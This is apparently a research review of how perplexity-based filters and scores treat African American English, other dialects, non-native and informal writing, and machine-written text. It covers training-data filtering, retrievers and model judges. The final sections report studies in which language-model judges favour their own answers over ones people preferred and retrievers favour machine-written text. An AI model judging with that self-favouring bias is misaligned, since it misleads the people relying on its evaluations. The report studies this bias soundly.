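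Deleting 5% of characters removes about one letter in every four words. AAE therefore scores roughly like standard English with frequent typing errors, although it contains no errors by its own rules. The ratios for AAE and for deleted characters are both much lower on the reasoning problems, so the difference probably has more to do with the texts than with how strong the dialect is. A whole problem gives a model more context than a single sentence does, and its numbers and names stay the same in both versions.

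The figures for Indian and Singaporean English need more caution because they come only from the rule-based collection. A program can put more dialect features into a sentence than any speaker would, and the result might look odd to speakers of that dialect too. For AAE, the rule-based ratio is close to the ratio for real tweets, which is somewhat reassuring, but there is no such check for the other four dialects.

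*Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (Deas, Grieser and colleagues, 2023) found a gap in the same direction with a different method. The researchers collected 346 AAE texts from tweets, Reddit, interviews, focus groups and song lyrics, and four AAE speakers rewrote them in mainstream English. The researchers then hid phrases and measured how well three older models, GPT-3, BART and T5, predicted them. Perplexity was generally higher for the AAE phrases, and the gap was largest for verb phrases. AAE has verb forms that mainstream English lacks, such as the habitual "be" in "he be running", which means he runs regularly.

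### Larger models and the same gap

*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) tested whether larger models handle dialects better, using DeepMind's Gopher family, whose models range from 44 million to 280 billion parameters. Tweets in African American English had higher perplexity than tweets in white-aligned English at every size. Perplexity fell at about the same rate for both as model size increased, so the gap did not close.

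These tweets came from a corpus that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) describe in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. Their statistical model learned which words go with which neighbourhoods from census data for the places people tweeted from. They then collected all 830,000 tweets by users who had at least an 80% probability of using terms associated with African Americans. The white-aligned corpus, built in the same way, has 7.3 million.

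The two sets of tweets are not matched for meaning, so some of the gap could come from topic. The method also selects users with distinctive vocabulary, whose writing may be harder for models to predict than the average AAE speaker's. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which uses the same corpus as a fairness test, gives an example from each set. The AAE tweet is all in capitals and contains "FONE" for "phone" and "KUZ" for "because". The white-aligned tweet mistakenly uses "defiantly" for "definitely", but "defiantly" is a dictionary word.

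Yang's results suggest that the gap persists in newer models. All nine base models in one test, from 1 to 12 billion parameters, had a higher loss on the AAE reasoning problems. The average differences ranged from 0.47 to 0.66 per token, or perplexity ratios of 1.6 to 1.9, and Yang found no trend with model size.

### AAE after AAE

A passage of AAE in a model's context should make further AAE more predictable. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (July 2026) tests whether this removes the gap. The researchers used a Gemini model to translate 17,479 AAE tweets into standard English, then split both versions into an opening and a continuation. They calculated the perplexity of each continuation after each opening, using six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters.

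All six models gave the standard continuation lower perplexity, even when the opening was in AAE. The table compares continuations that match their openings in a test set of 2,000 pairs.

| Model | AAE after AAE | Standard after standard | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 123.9 | 26.7 | 4.6 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 85.8 | 20.6 | 4.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 82.8 | 23.3 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 142.8 | 28.1 | 5.1 |
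| Gemma 3 | 133.4 | 56.3 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.7 | 15.5 | 4.4 |

Five of these ratios are higher than the 2.89 that Yang found for tweets. The translations may explain part of the difference. Text written by language models tends to have low perplexity, so a machine translation makes the standard version look more predictable than a person's rewrite would. Still, an input screen that scored each message in the context of the user's earlier ones would probably treat AAE and standard English differently.

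A model's perplexity scores also didn't always match its multiple-choice answers. After an AAE opening, Gemma 3 picked the AAE continuation 63% of the time, although it assigned lower perplexity to the standard English one. Most of the other models usually picked standard English.

### Does high perplexity explain weaker reasoning?

Models also solve fewer problems when the question is in AAE. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReDial, the dataset that Yang later used in a corrected form. It pairs 1,216 reasoning problems in standard English with AAE versions written by 13 AAE speakers. The models tested in the 2024 paper solved an average of 59.7% of the problems in standard English and 52.9% in AAE.

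They measured perplexity with three of these models.

| Model | Standard English | AAE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.4 | 17.5 | 1.9 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 5.9 | 12.5 | 2.1 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 7.1 | 15.9 | 2.2 |

If high perplexity caused the weaker reasoning, any other change that raised perplexity as much should weaken reasoning to a similar degree. Lin and colleagues tested this by replacing, deleting and inserting more and more characters and words in the standard questions, until their perplexity exceeded that of the AAE versions. These errors lowered success rates, but the two larger models still did worse on AAE questions than on error-filled questions with similar perplexity.

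Yang's results agree. Deleting 15% of the characters in the standard problems raised perplexity by a factor of 2.06, compared with 1.65 for AAE. But the deletions lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points, while AAE lowered it by 3.1.

Perplexity therefore explains at most part of the weaker reasoning, and something specific to the dialect must also matter. Lin and colleagues point to phrasing. In one example, GPT-4o treated "you gon' write a python function" followed by a name as a general statement rather than an instruction to use that name. Typing errors rarely change how a sentence works. A perplexity filter can't distinguish the misspelled question from the AAE question, because it would give both the same score.

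### Social class in television dialogue

In *Classist Tools*, Cercas Curry, Talat and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar gap between social classes. Class is sensitive information to collect from real people, so they used 95,000 lines of dialogue from 19 television shows and films. They labelled each show by the class and race of its main characters, then scored the lines with three models of about 7 billion parameters. The table gives mean perplexity for the shows they labelled as American.

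| Class of main characters | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 329 | 275 |
| Lower and middle | | 343 |
| Middle | | 229 |
| Middle and upper | 260 | 206 |
| Upper | | 302 |

The researchers conclude that lower status leads to higher perplexity. The two groups of Black characters fit this conclusion, but the pattern among white characters is uneven, and upper-class characters have higher perplexity than lower-class ones.

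Several of these groups contain a single show. The white upper-class group is *Arrested Development*, a comedy full of wordplay, and the white middle-class group is *Big Little Lies*. A difference between groups could easily come from genre, plot or a particular writer's style. The researchers did find some statistically significant differences, but their tests compare sentences, and thousands of sentences from one show are not independent examples of how a class speaks. Scriptwriters also wrote all the dialogue, so the study measures how television portrays class. It gives some reason to suspect a gap between real speakers but no reliable estimate of its size.

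### Non-native writers

The best-known result on non-native writers comes from detectors of AI-written text, which often use low perplexity as a sign that a machine wrote something. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly classified 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they made almost no mistakes on 88 essays by American eighth-graders.

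All seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. Liang and colleagues suggest that a limited range of expression makes some non-native writing easy to predict. A filter that rejects high perplexity would be less likely to reject these essays than the others, so the study is not evidence that input screens for adversarial suffixes penalise non-native writers.

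Filters that penalise low perplexity could instead catch careful, plainly worded text by people writing in a second language. NVIDIA's length rule could flag such messages, and a training filter that keeps only the middle range of perplexity could discard such text.

Later work suggests that this bias is avoidable, at least in detectors. In *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment* (2024), Jiang, Hao and colleagues trained detectors on a large sample of essays from the GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants. The detectors used perplexity along with other features of the writing, and showed no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. This result applies to detectors trained on the kind of essay they are used on, and doesn't refute the bias that Liang and colleagues found in the seven detectors they tested.

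Exam essays are only one kind of non-native writing. A hurried message with misspellings, unusual word order or words from another language could have high perplexity. The same person could therefore trigger a low-perplexity rule with an essay and a high-perplexity rule with a chat message.

### Why dialects score high

The main cause of dialect text's high perplexity is most likely that models are trained on too little of it to learn its grammar, vocabulary and spelling well. Tokenization seems to matter less.

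**Rarity.** Deas and colleagues cite an estimate that only 0.07% of the documents in the web corpus C4 reflect AAE. To see how much this rarity could raise perplexity, suppose a model had learned AAE perfectly but assigned only a 0.07% probability to a text being in it. This would add at most ln(1/0.0007), or about 7.3 nats, to the total log loss on an AAE text of any length, because the model would predict the dialect well after the first few words. Spread over a 19-token tweet, that would raise perplexity by a factor of at most 1.47, and over 200 tokens by at most 1.04.

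The measured ratios are mostly well above this, so the low probability that the models assign to AAE appearing cannot be the whole explanation. Either the models have not learned AAE well, or AAE tweets are inherently harder to predict, perhaps because their spelling varies more. The results for AAE text that follows an AAE opening fit this conclusion, since the opening already shows the dialect.

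A little extra training doesn't solve the problem. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* fine-tuned its six models on 7,000 pairs in which the continuation matched the dialect of the opening, and the perplexity of AAE fell by only 2% to 9%. Because 7,000 pairs is tiny compared with a pretraining corpus, this result is weak evidence of what a much larger share of AAE in pretraining would do.

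**Spelling and grammar.** Spelling clearly contributes to the gap in tweets, where writers use forms like "kuz" and "jus". But the rule-based sentences, which differ from standard English mainly in grammar, have ratios at least as high as the tweets. Lin and colleagues also found that the tokens that best distinguish AAE from standard English in ReDial include the ordinary words "up" (as in "wrap it up") and "in". Correcting spelling before scoring would therefore remove only part of the gap.

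Some grammatical differences raise perplexity because it is calculated from an average over tokens, and leaving out easily predicted tokens raises that average. AAE speakers can say "she at work", for example, omitting an "is" that a model would have predicted easily. Suppose a sentence has ten tokens with an average negative log-probability of 3, which gives a perplexity of 20. If a dialect omits two tokens that contributed only 0.2 each, the average of the remaining eight is 3.7, and the perplexity doubles to 40 even though none of those eight has become less probable. This may partly explain the high ratios for Indian and Singaporean English, whose versions of the test sentences typically used fewer tokens than the standard ones.

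**Tokenization.** Tokenizers split AAE into slightly more pieces than standard English, an average of 0.07 more tokens per word in Yang's tests. For example, a tokenizer may keep "building" whole but break "buildin'" into three. But more pieces don't necessarily mean higher perplexity. Among Yang's translations, Khmer versions of the rule-based collection's sentences had 0.24 times the perplexity of the English originals, and French versions 0.64 times, which doesn't mean that the models know Khmer better than English.

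Yang also tried to remove the tokenizer's influence by feeding nine models their text one character at a time. This didn't consistently narrow the gap between AAE and standard English. The models were more uncertain about the next token in AAE in 93% of pairs, the same share as with the normal tokenizer. The test is limited because the models had learned from normally tokenized text and could have picked up the effects of tokenization during training. But it does show that changing the tokenizer on a finished reference model would be unlikely to make a filter fair to AAE.

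### From a perplexity ratio to a rejection rate

A filter's rejection rate also depends on the threshold and on how much perplexity varies between texts, so a ratio of 3 doesn't mean that it rejects three times as many texts. The following illustration assumes that the logarithm of perplexity follows a bell curve, with the same spread for standard English and the dialect. None of the studies measured this for a real filter.

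A threshold that rejects 1% of standard texts is 2.33 standard deviations above their average log-perplexity. A perplexity ratio of r raises the dialect's average by ln r. If the standard deviation is 1, a ratio of 1.65 raises the average by 0.50, to 1.83 below the threshold, and the filter rejects about 3% of dialect texts. A ratio of 3.13 raises it by 1.14, and the filter rejects about 12%.

| Perplexity ratio | Rejected if the assumed spread is 0.5 | If it is 1 | If it is 1.5 |
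|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard English) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.65 (AAE, reasoning problems) | 9% | 3% | 2% |
| 3.13 (AAE, changed by rule) | 48% | 12% | 6% |
| 4.92 (Singaporean English, changed by rule) | 81% | 23% | 10% |

The assumed spread matters a great deal. Cercas Curry and colleagues report standard deviations for their television dialogue that imply a spread between 1.2 and 1.5, if the scores follow the same kind of curve. But these are single lines of dialogue, and the scores of longer texts should vary less. If they do, the same ratio would harm a long document more than a short message. But ratios may also be smaller for longer texts, as they were for the reasoning problems.

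The gap between dialect and standard texts also depends on the filter's threshold. NVIDIA reports a false positive rate of 0.04% for its prefix and suffix rule. With a spread of 1 and a ratio of 3.13, a filter that rejects 0.04% of standard texts would reject 1.3% of dialect texts, 34 times the rate for standard texts. A training filter that discards the highest-scoring third of standard texts would discard 76% of dialect texts, only 2.3 times the rate. An input screen with a higher threshold therefore stops fewer dialect speakers, but they make up a larger proportion of the people it stops by mistake.

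## Do filters remove dialects and informal writing?

Most of the training-data filters that researchers have tested give African American English (AAE) lower scores than white mainstream English, so they probably remove more of it. The evidence on perplexity filters is thin and mixed. Two of the main studies tested a perplexity filter, but the first does not describe its result in words and the second did not look at dialect. Much of the other evidence comes from quality classifiers, which can behave quite differently from perplexity filters.

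### How much AAE corpora contain

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open, mostly English corpora for documents in AAE. They used the statistical model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor had built from tweets, and counted a document if AAE was its most probable label. The table gives some of the results.

| Corpus | Documents labelled AAE |
|---|---|
| RedPajama, second version | 0.18% |
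| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 without its block list | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| RedPajama, first version | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu (educational pages only) | 0.0009% |

The share was 26 times higher in the lightly filtered second version of RedPajama than in the first, whose developers had discarded CCNet's high-perplexity tail. The difference may not come from perplexity filtering, because the first version also went through a classifier that kept only pages resembling Wikipedia's references. Deas and colleagues also count only 20.8 billion documents in the second version, while its tail alone has 80.5 billion. Their copy therefore probably lacked most or all of the tail too, in which case the perplexity split can't explain the difference.

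C4 allows a cleaner comparison, because two versions of it differ only in whether a block list of offensive words was applied. The list removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those labelled AAE. It also made the omission of "is" or "are", as in "he running", much less common relative to other AAE features. The block list doesn't use perplexity, but it shows that a filter built for another purpose can disproportionately remove text in a dialect.

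### Sixteen filters on the same text

Deas and colleagues took documents from the second version of RedPajama that the statistical model gave at least an 80% probability of being AAE, and an equal number with at least an 80% probability of being white-aligned English. They ran 16 filters on both groups, put the scores on a common scale, and reversed the sign of perplexity so that a higher score always meant a text was more likely to be kept. Thirteen filters gave the AAE group a lower average score, including some meant to detect English and others meant to detect toxic text.

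The paper describes only one of the 16 filters as a perplexity filter, an n-gram model trained on Wikipedia. Its text does not say whether that filter is among the 13. It names two of the three exceptions, both classifiers trained to recognise Wikipedia articles. The count of 13 is therefore good evidence about filters in general but weak evidence about perplexity filters.

The two exceptions also suggest that a filter modelled on Wikipedia need not penalise AAE. They may have favoured the AAE group because of its topics. Many of the documents the statistical model labels as AAE contain the names of musicians, and Wikipedia has a lot of text about musicians. A classifier based on single words and short phrases could therefore score these documents highly. A perplexity model might score them poorly, because a list of names is hard to predict even if each name is familiar.

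### How reliable the AAE labels are

Three AAE speakers with a background in linguistics or computational linguistics together checked a sample of 1,054 C4 documents that the statistical model had labelled as AAE. The table shows how often they found features of AAE.

| Probability of AAE, according to the model | Texts in which annotators found AAE |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 36.3% |
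| 0.7 to 0.8 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 30.9% |
| Above 0.9 | 23.0% |

The model mislabelled more than half of the documents at every confidence level, and its error rate was highest where it was most confident. Many of the mislabelled documents were lists of search terms and artists' names. Others were in different language varieties, such as Hawaiian Creole.

This weakens the comparison of 16 filters, which used only documents that scored above 0.8. In C4, annotators confirmed only about 30% of such documents as AAE. If the RedPajama documents are similar, most of the "AAE" group was not AAE, and filters may often have given it low scores because of keyword lists. The corpus percentages are also uncertain because they include many false matches, though the model must also miss some real AAE.

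Text with AAE features may still be a poor sample of how people speak. The annotators thought 51% of such texts in C4 were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of these seemed machine-written, and some came from companies imitating AAE on social media. About 12% of the AAE-labelled documents in C4 shared a run of eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. Keeping more of this material would add AAE features to a corpus without necessarily making it more representative of AAE speakers.

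Deas and colleagues also tested the filters on AAE from known sources, which avoids much of the labelling problem. Eleven of the 16 filters favoured transcripts of spoken AAE over both tweets and hip hop lyrics, and 12 favoured tweets over lyrics. Register therefore affects the scores of texts in the same dialect. The test included no mainstream English, so it can't show whether the filters prefer one dialect to another.

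Transcripts like these are rare online, and the researchers suggest that the choice of sources may affect the amount of AAE in a corpus more than filtering does. The earlier illustration supports this. Its filter discards a third of standard texts and 76% of dialect texts, so if AAE starts at 0.18% of a corpus, filtering would reduce it to about 0.065%. This is a large relative loss, but even without the filter, fewer than one document in 500 would be in AAE.

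### From a low score to a removed page

Deas and colleagues compared average scores, but a lower average does not show how many more pages a filter would remove at a given threshold. Their samples were so large that a gap of about a hundredth of a standard deviation would be statistically significant. The table shows how gaps of different sizes would affect removal, again assuming the scores follow bell curves with the same spread.

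| Gap between the averages, in standard deviations | AAE removed if the filter removes a third of mainstream texts | AAE removed if it removes 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 33.7% | 1.03% |
| 0.1 | 37% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 3.4% |

A filter could therefore count as one of the thirteen and still remove almost equal shares of both groups.

The group with the worse average score can even lose a smaller share of its pages. Suppose the averages differ by 0.1 but the AAE scores vary less, with a spread of 0.7 instead of 1. A filter that removes a third of mainstream texts would then remove 32% of AAE texts. Real web pages also differ in more than dialect. For example, the AAE-labelled documents in the comparison were about a third shorter than the others, which could affect their perplexity scores.

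### School newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, asked whether a filter scores some communities' writing higher than others'. They rebuilt the filter OpenAI described for GPT-3 and ran it on 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools. This filter is a quality classifier, not a perplexity filter. It learned to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from random Common Crawl pages, and it outputs the probability that a text is high quality.

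Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. With other factors held equal, a school in an entirely rural county averaged about 7 percentage points below one in an entirely urban county. A doubling of local home values was associated with a 1-point increase. All the demographic factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

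Topic had much larger effects. Compared with opinion articles about food, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher, and those about sports scored about 25 points higher. The comparison between schools does not control for topic, so some of the gap between rural and urban schools could come from what students chose to write about. Style had a smaller effect, with articles containing "I", "we" or "you" scoring 5 points lower.

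Gururangan and colleagues then found that the filter's scores mostly did not match other measures of quality. The filter scored reliable and unreliable news sources about equally. It gave prize-winning poetry and drama lower scores than fiction, including fan fiction. For 12,100 essays from the TOEFL English exam, the scores depended far more on the essay question than on the examiners' marks.

Some of these preferences probably carry over to perplexity filters. Wikipedia has few sentences with "I" or "you", so an n-gram model trained on it should also give personal writing higher perplexity. The classifier's preference for long articles may not carry over, because perplexity is an average over tokens.

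### Website authors and a real perplexity filter

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of filter on the same pages. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted what the owners wrote about themselves, and took one other page from each site to filter. Their ten filters were CCNet's perplexity model for English, four quality classifiers (including the GPT-3 type), four language detectors, and a set of rules about length, symbols and repetition.

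They also simulated removal, for example by dropping the worst-scoring 10% of pages. The table shows the topics that lost the largest share of pages under two filters that use Wikipedia as their standard for good text. Each topic is named by its most typical words.

| Wikipedia perplexity filter | Removed | Wikipedia classifier | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| fashion, women | 24% | service, cleaning | 22% |
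| online, store | 23% | home, homes | 20% |
| quality, equipment | 21% | insurance, care | 16% |
| products, quality | 21% | marketing, digital | 16% |
| furniture, jewelry | 20% | event, events | 15% |

The lists have no topic in common. Across all 50 topics, the correlation between the two filters' average scores was only 0.38. The perplexity filter's scores correlated much more closely with those of a language detector, at 0.86. When Lucy and colleagues read some pages that the detectors scored low, they found product names and specifications. The perplexity filter seems to have responded mainly to whether a page contained ordinary English sentences, while the classifier responded more to whether the page's subject belonged in an encyclopedia.

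This limits what the school newspapers can show about perplexity. The strong topic preferences are the least likely to apply to perplexity filters, because quality classifiers and perplexity filters prefer such different topics. There is better evidence that both prefer higher-status authors. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all four quality classifiers and on the perplexity filter. As expected, longer pages scored higher on the classifiers but not on the perplexity filter.

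Lucy and colleagues found that every filter favoured individuals' pages over organisations' pages overall, although they had expected the opposite because organisations can pay for editing. When they compared pages on the same topic, this held for all but one filter, a classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites. Organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive and contained more "words" without letters. Blogging was among the five most removed topics for three of the four quality classifiers, but not for the perplexity filter.

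However, personal websites are a favourable test of informal writing, because people describing themselves on their own sites may write more carefully than people posting in forums or commenting on blogs. Wenzek and colleagues found both forum text and blog comments in CCNet's tail. The researchers who studied the websites did not examine race or dialect. They also started from pages that a language detector had already accepted as English, so their test excluded any dialect pages the detector had rejected.

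### Was the lost writing useful for training?

Removing informal writing would matter less to a developer if models learned little from it. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) tested the value of different registers by training a separate model on each and averaging its scores on nine common benchmarks. Every model had 1.71 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, which an automatic classifier had sorted by register.

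The formality of the training text did not predict model performance well. The model trained on opinion text, which includes reviews and personal opinion blogs, ranked fourth among the nine main registers and three narrower categories. The model trained on news was among the worst, although three of the four quality classifiers in *AboutMe* rated news pages highly. Models trained on discussion forums and on speech, such as interviews, also did poorly, and the model trained on lyrics and poems had one of the lowest scores.

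Mixtures of registers are closer to what developers use. Adding opinion text to a mixture of instructions and descriptions raised the average score considerably, and the resulting mixture did better than FineWeb, a carefully filtered web corpus. Adding discussion forums to a similar mixture lowered the score, and adding speech did not restore it. The total amount of text was fixed, so each addition reduced the share of the other registers. The lower scores may mean only that forum text and speech were less useful than the text they replaced.

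A filter that removed opinion blogs would therefore probably harm a model's scores on these benchmarks, while one that removed forum posts might improve them slightly. But the benchmarks mostly test school science, general knowledge and common sense. Myntti and colleagues point out that none measures what a model might learn from lyrics. Deas and colleagues likewise note that such benchmarks are unlikely to contain AAE, so a developer who chooses filters by these scores would not notice if a model became worse at understanding it.

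### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published experiment that trains one model with a perplexity filter and another without it, then tests both on dialect. Several studies have part of the design:

- Muennighoff and colleagues trained models with and without perplexity filtering but compared them on general benchmarks.
- *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) compares models trained with and without quality filters, including on toxicity tasks, but the filters are of another kind.
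- *Dolma* (2024) reports how filters for personal information affect trained models, and includes AAE tweets among its test texts.
- Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*, trained six matched models on different corpora and tested them on AAE and white-aligned tweets. The corpora differ in sources and in many processing steps, so a gap between two models can't be traced to one filter.

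Research on toxicity filters gives some reason to expect perplexity filters to harm dialects. The 2023 survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* cites two studies from 2021 which found that removing toxic text from training data marginalises dialects. But toxicity filters often react to particular words, so the effect of perplexity filters could be much larger or smaller.

Yang trained no models but calculated each text's gradient, the direction in which training on that text would move the model's parameters. The AAE and standard versions of the same problem had an average gradient similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated problems in standard English. This could mean that standard text is a poor substitute for AAE in training, so a model loses something when a filter removes AAE. But deleting 15% of the characters from the standard version gave almost the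 same similarity, 0.36, so the measure may only show that AAE and text with missing characters both surprise the model.

A direct test would need at least three models trained from the same pool of text: one on the whole pool, one on the text a perplexity filter keeps, and one on a random selection the same size as the filtered text. Researchers could then compare the models' accuracy on matched questions in AAE and standard English. A fourth model, trained on the filtered text with the AAE documents put back, would show whether losing those documents caused any difference. Because AAE makes up so little of the web text in current corpora, the effect might be too small to measure unless researchers first added more AAE to the pool.

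## What happens when one model decides what normal text is?

If filtered text is used to train the model for the next round of filtering, the writing that the filter tends to remove can become rarer with each round. Ordinary pipelines mostly avoid this because they start from a new web crawl and often use a fixed reference model. Machine-written text could recreate this feedback loop, since it tends to have low perplexity and people publish a lot of it. Researchers have tested parts of this process, but apparently not all of it together.

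### The circularity argument

The argument has four steps:

1. A developer trains a model on selected text that contains little of some language variety.
2. The model predicts that variety poorly, so it gives it high perplexity.
3. The developer scores new text with this model and drops much of the variety.
4. The survivors train the next model, which sees even less of the variety, and the process repeats.

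Suppose a language variety makes up 5% of a corpus, and the filter keeps 30% of its documents but 60% of all others. Of 10,000 documents, 150 in the variety and 5,700 others remain, so the variety's share falls to 2.6%. If two more rounds filter the remaining documents at the same rates, the share falls to 1.3% and then 0.7%. The ratio of the variety to everything else halves each time, because 30% is half of 60%.

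This toy case assumes that each round filters only the texts kept in the previous round and that the keep rates never change. Both assumptions are doubtful. A filter that reuses the same scores and threshold removes nothing in the second round, because every remaining text has already passed. To remove more, the developer would have to tighten the threshold, and the gap between the keep rates would then narrow, because the variety's most unusual texts are already gone. The table compares the toy case with three alternatives. Its second row assumes that log-perplexity follows bell curves with equal spread.

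| What each round filters | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors, constant keep rates | 2.6% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Survivors, same scores, stricter threshold | 2.6% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Half survivors and half new crawl, constant keep rates | 2.6% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| New crawl only, constant keep rates | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

When a fixed reference model filters a new crawl, the variety loses about half of its share once, and the loss doesn't grow. CCNet works this way, applying fixed Wikipedia models to new snapshots. Even when only half of the pool is new text, the variety's share stops falling at about 1.7%.

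Retraining the reference model on the texts that pass the filter would have the opposite effect, as step 2 says, but perhaps only a small one at first. By the same calculation as for AAE's rarity in C4, halving the share of a variety that the model has learned perfectly raises the perplexity of a 200-token text by at most 0.35%. Perplexity would rise a lot only if the model had too few examples left to learn from, which is a greater risk for varieties that were already rare.

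Some developers filter text that others have already filtered, as Sangraha's did with CulturaX. But that text went through only two rounds of filtering, each with a different reference model.

### Why machine-written text scores low

The feedback loop could also run outside the pipeline, if a model trained on filtered text writes new text, people publish it, and the next crawl collects it. A filter that keeps low-perplexity text may favour this model-written text over human writing.

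Machine-written text has low perplexity partly because programs favor tokens that a model rates as probable, which human writers have no reason to do. Suppose a model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the program picks tokens in exactly those proportions, the model's perplexity on its own output is 2.8. Developers often lower the "temperature", which makes the program pick the most probable tokens even more often. At a temperature of 0.5, the perplexity measured with the original probabilities is 2.5, and if the program always picks the top token, it is 2.0.

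LLM-generated text is also predictable to other models. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written passages with machine rewrites meant to preserve their meaning. The rewrites had lower perplexity under Qwen3-8B in all 12 collections, and Llama-3-8B gave the same pattern.

These were fluent rewrites scored by large neural models. An n-gram model trained on Wikipedia might rank them differently, and machine-written text doesn't always pass such filters. For example, BhashaKritika's filter flagged 15% of its synthetic Tamil. A filter that keeps the middle of the perplexity range would also drop some of the most predictable machine-written pages, so the concern applies mainly to filters that keep everything below a threshold.

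Nobody knows how much of a new crawl is machine-written. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) cites an estimate that up to 74% of newly indexed pages may contain text that AI wrote or modified, but calls this a projection. A page with one AI-edited paragraph would count towards the 74%, so the share of machine-written words must be lower.

### Do search systems prefer low perplexity?

Search systems influence which pages people read, link to and copy, so if they rank predictable text higher, they could change the web before any filter runs. Many now use a retriever, a neural model that scores how relevant each document is to a query. Several studies have found that retrievers rank machine rewrites above human originals with the same meaning.

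Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, attributed this to perplexity. They had Llama 2 rewrite documents at different temperatures and scored the results with the retriever ANCE. Lower temperatures gave lower perplexity and higher relevance scores, with correlations stronger than −0.8 in three collections. They also estimated the effect of perplexity on relevance scores for six retrievers in each collection. The effect was negative in 16 of the 18 cases but statistically significant in only ten, and they described it as relatively weak.

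Their estimate uses the difference between human and machine versions to isolate the effect of perplexity. That works only if rewriting affects relevance scores through perplexity alone. Huang and colleagues found that machine rewrites also use more specific words, which could raise the scores independently of perplexity.

Two replies from 2026 point to training instead. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) tested retrievers before and after supervised training on pairs of queries and relevant passages. The table shows results for one retriever, Contriever, on scientific claims (SciFact) and general questions (NQ320K). Each figure is the gap between the ranking scores of human and machine text, as a percentage of their average, and is positive when human text scored higher.

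| Contriever's supervised training | SciFact | NQ320K |
|---|---|---|
| None | +19.9 | +17.7 |
| MS MARCO, a large general collection | −25.5 | −22.6 |
| The same collection as the test, human-written | −16.5 | +96.4 |
| The same collection as the test, machine-written | −57.1 | −49.7 |

Of the results here, the last row comes closest to showing one cycle of the feedback loop. After training on machine-written passages, Contriever preferred such passages, and the same happened in seven of eight combinations of retriever and collection. Xion and Nejdl warn that this could become a feedback loop as machine-written text spreads.

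They also checked whether the passage with lower perplexity got the higher relevance score. It did only 42% of the time for Contriever on SciFact, and most other results were close to 50%, which is chance. To measure the retriever's own perplexity, they attached BERT's original word-prediction layer to the retrained retriever. The two may no longer have worked well together, and a noisy measure would also give results near 50%, so the test weakens the perplexity explanation but doesn't rule it out.

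Huang and colleagues suggest that low perplexity could matter indirectly, through what retrievers learn. In MS MARCO, passages that people had marked as relevant had lower perplexity than the rest of the collection, so a retriever can learn to treat fluent wording as a sign of relevance and later apply the same shortcut to machine-written text. Across 57.6 million query-document pairs, however, the correlation between perplexity and relevance score was only −0.02 to −0.03, so perplexity alone would account for at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores. It could still affect which of two equally relevant passages ranks higher.

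### Do model judges prefer it?

Developers also ask language models to judge answers, and sometimes train new models on the answers the judge prefers. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared such judgements with human ones on pairs of chatbot answers. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time. When they preferred the other model's answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time.

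One study tested whether language models used as judges favour their own answers because those answers have low perplexity. Four of the six open models tested favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and for those four it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer. Several Llama models showed a similar pattern.

Wataoka and colleagues' results are good evidence that LLM judges score predictable text higher, but weaker evidence that this explains self-preference. They couldn't measure perplexity for GPT-4, the model with the strongest self-preference, so they didn't test the explanation on it. One of the four open models, oasst-pythia-12b, underrated its own answers even though it scored low-perplexity text higher.

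Newer judge models still favour their own code when perplexity is similar. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured how often judges wrongly passed answers that had failed a specific requirement. Among the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity, nine open models were 1.48 times as likely to make this mistake for their own code as for unrelated models' code. The ratio was 1.03 for medical answers, and there was no clear self-preference on a test of following instructions. Something besides perplexity must contribute to the bias on code, unless differences in perplexity within that quarter explain it.

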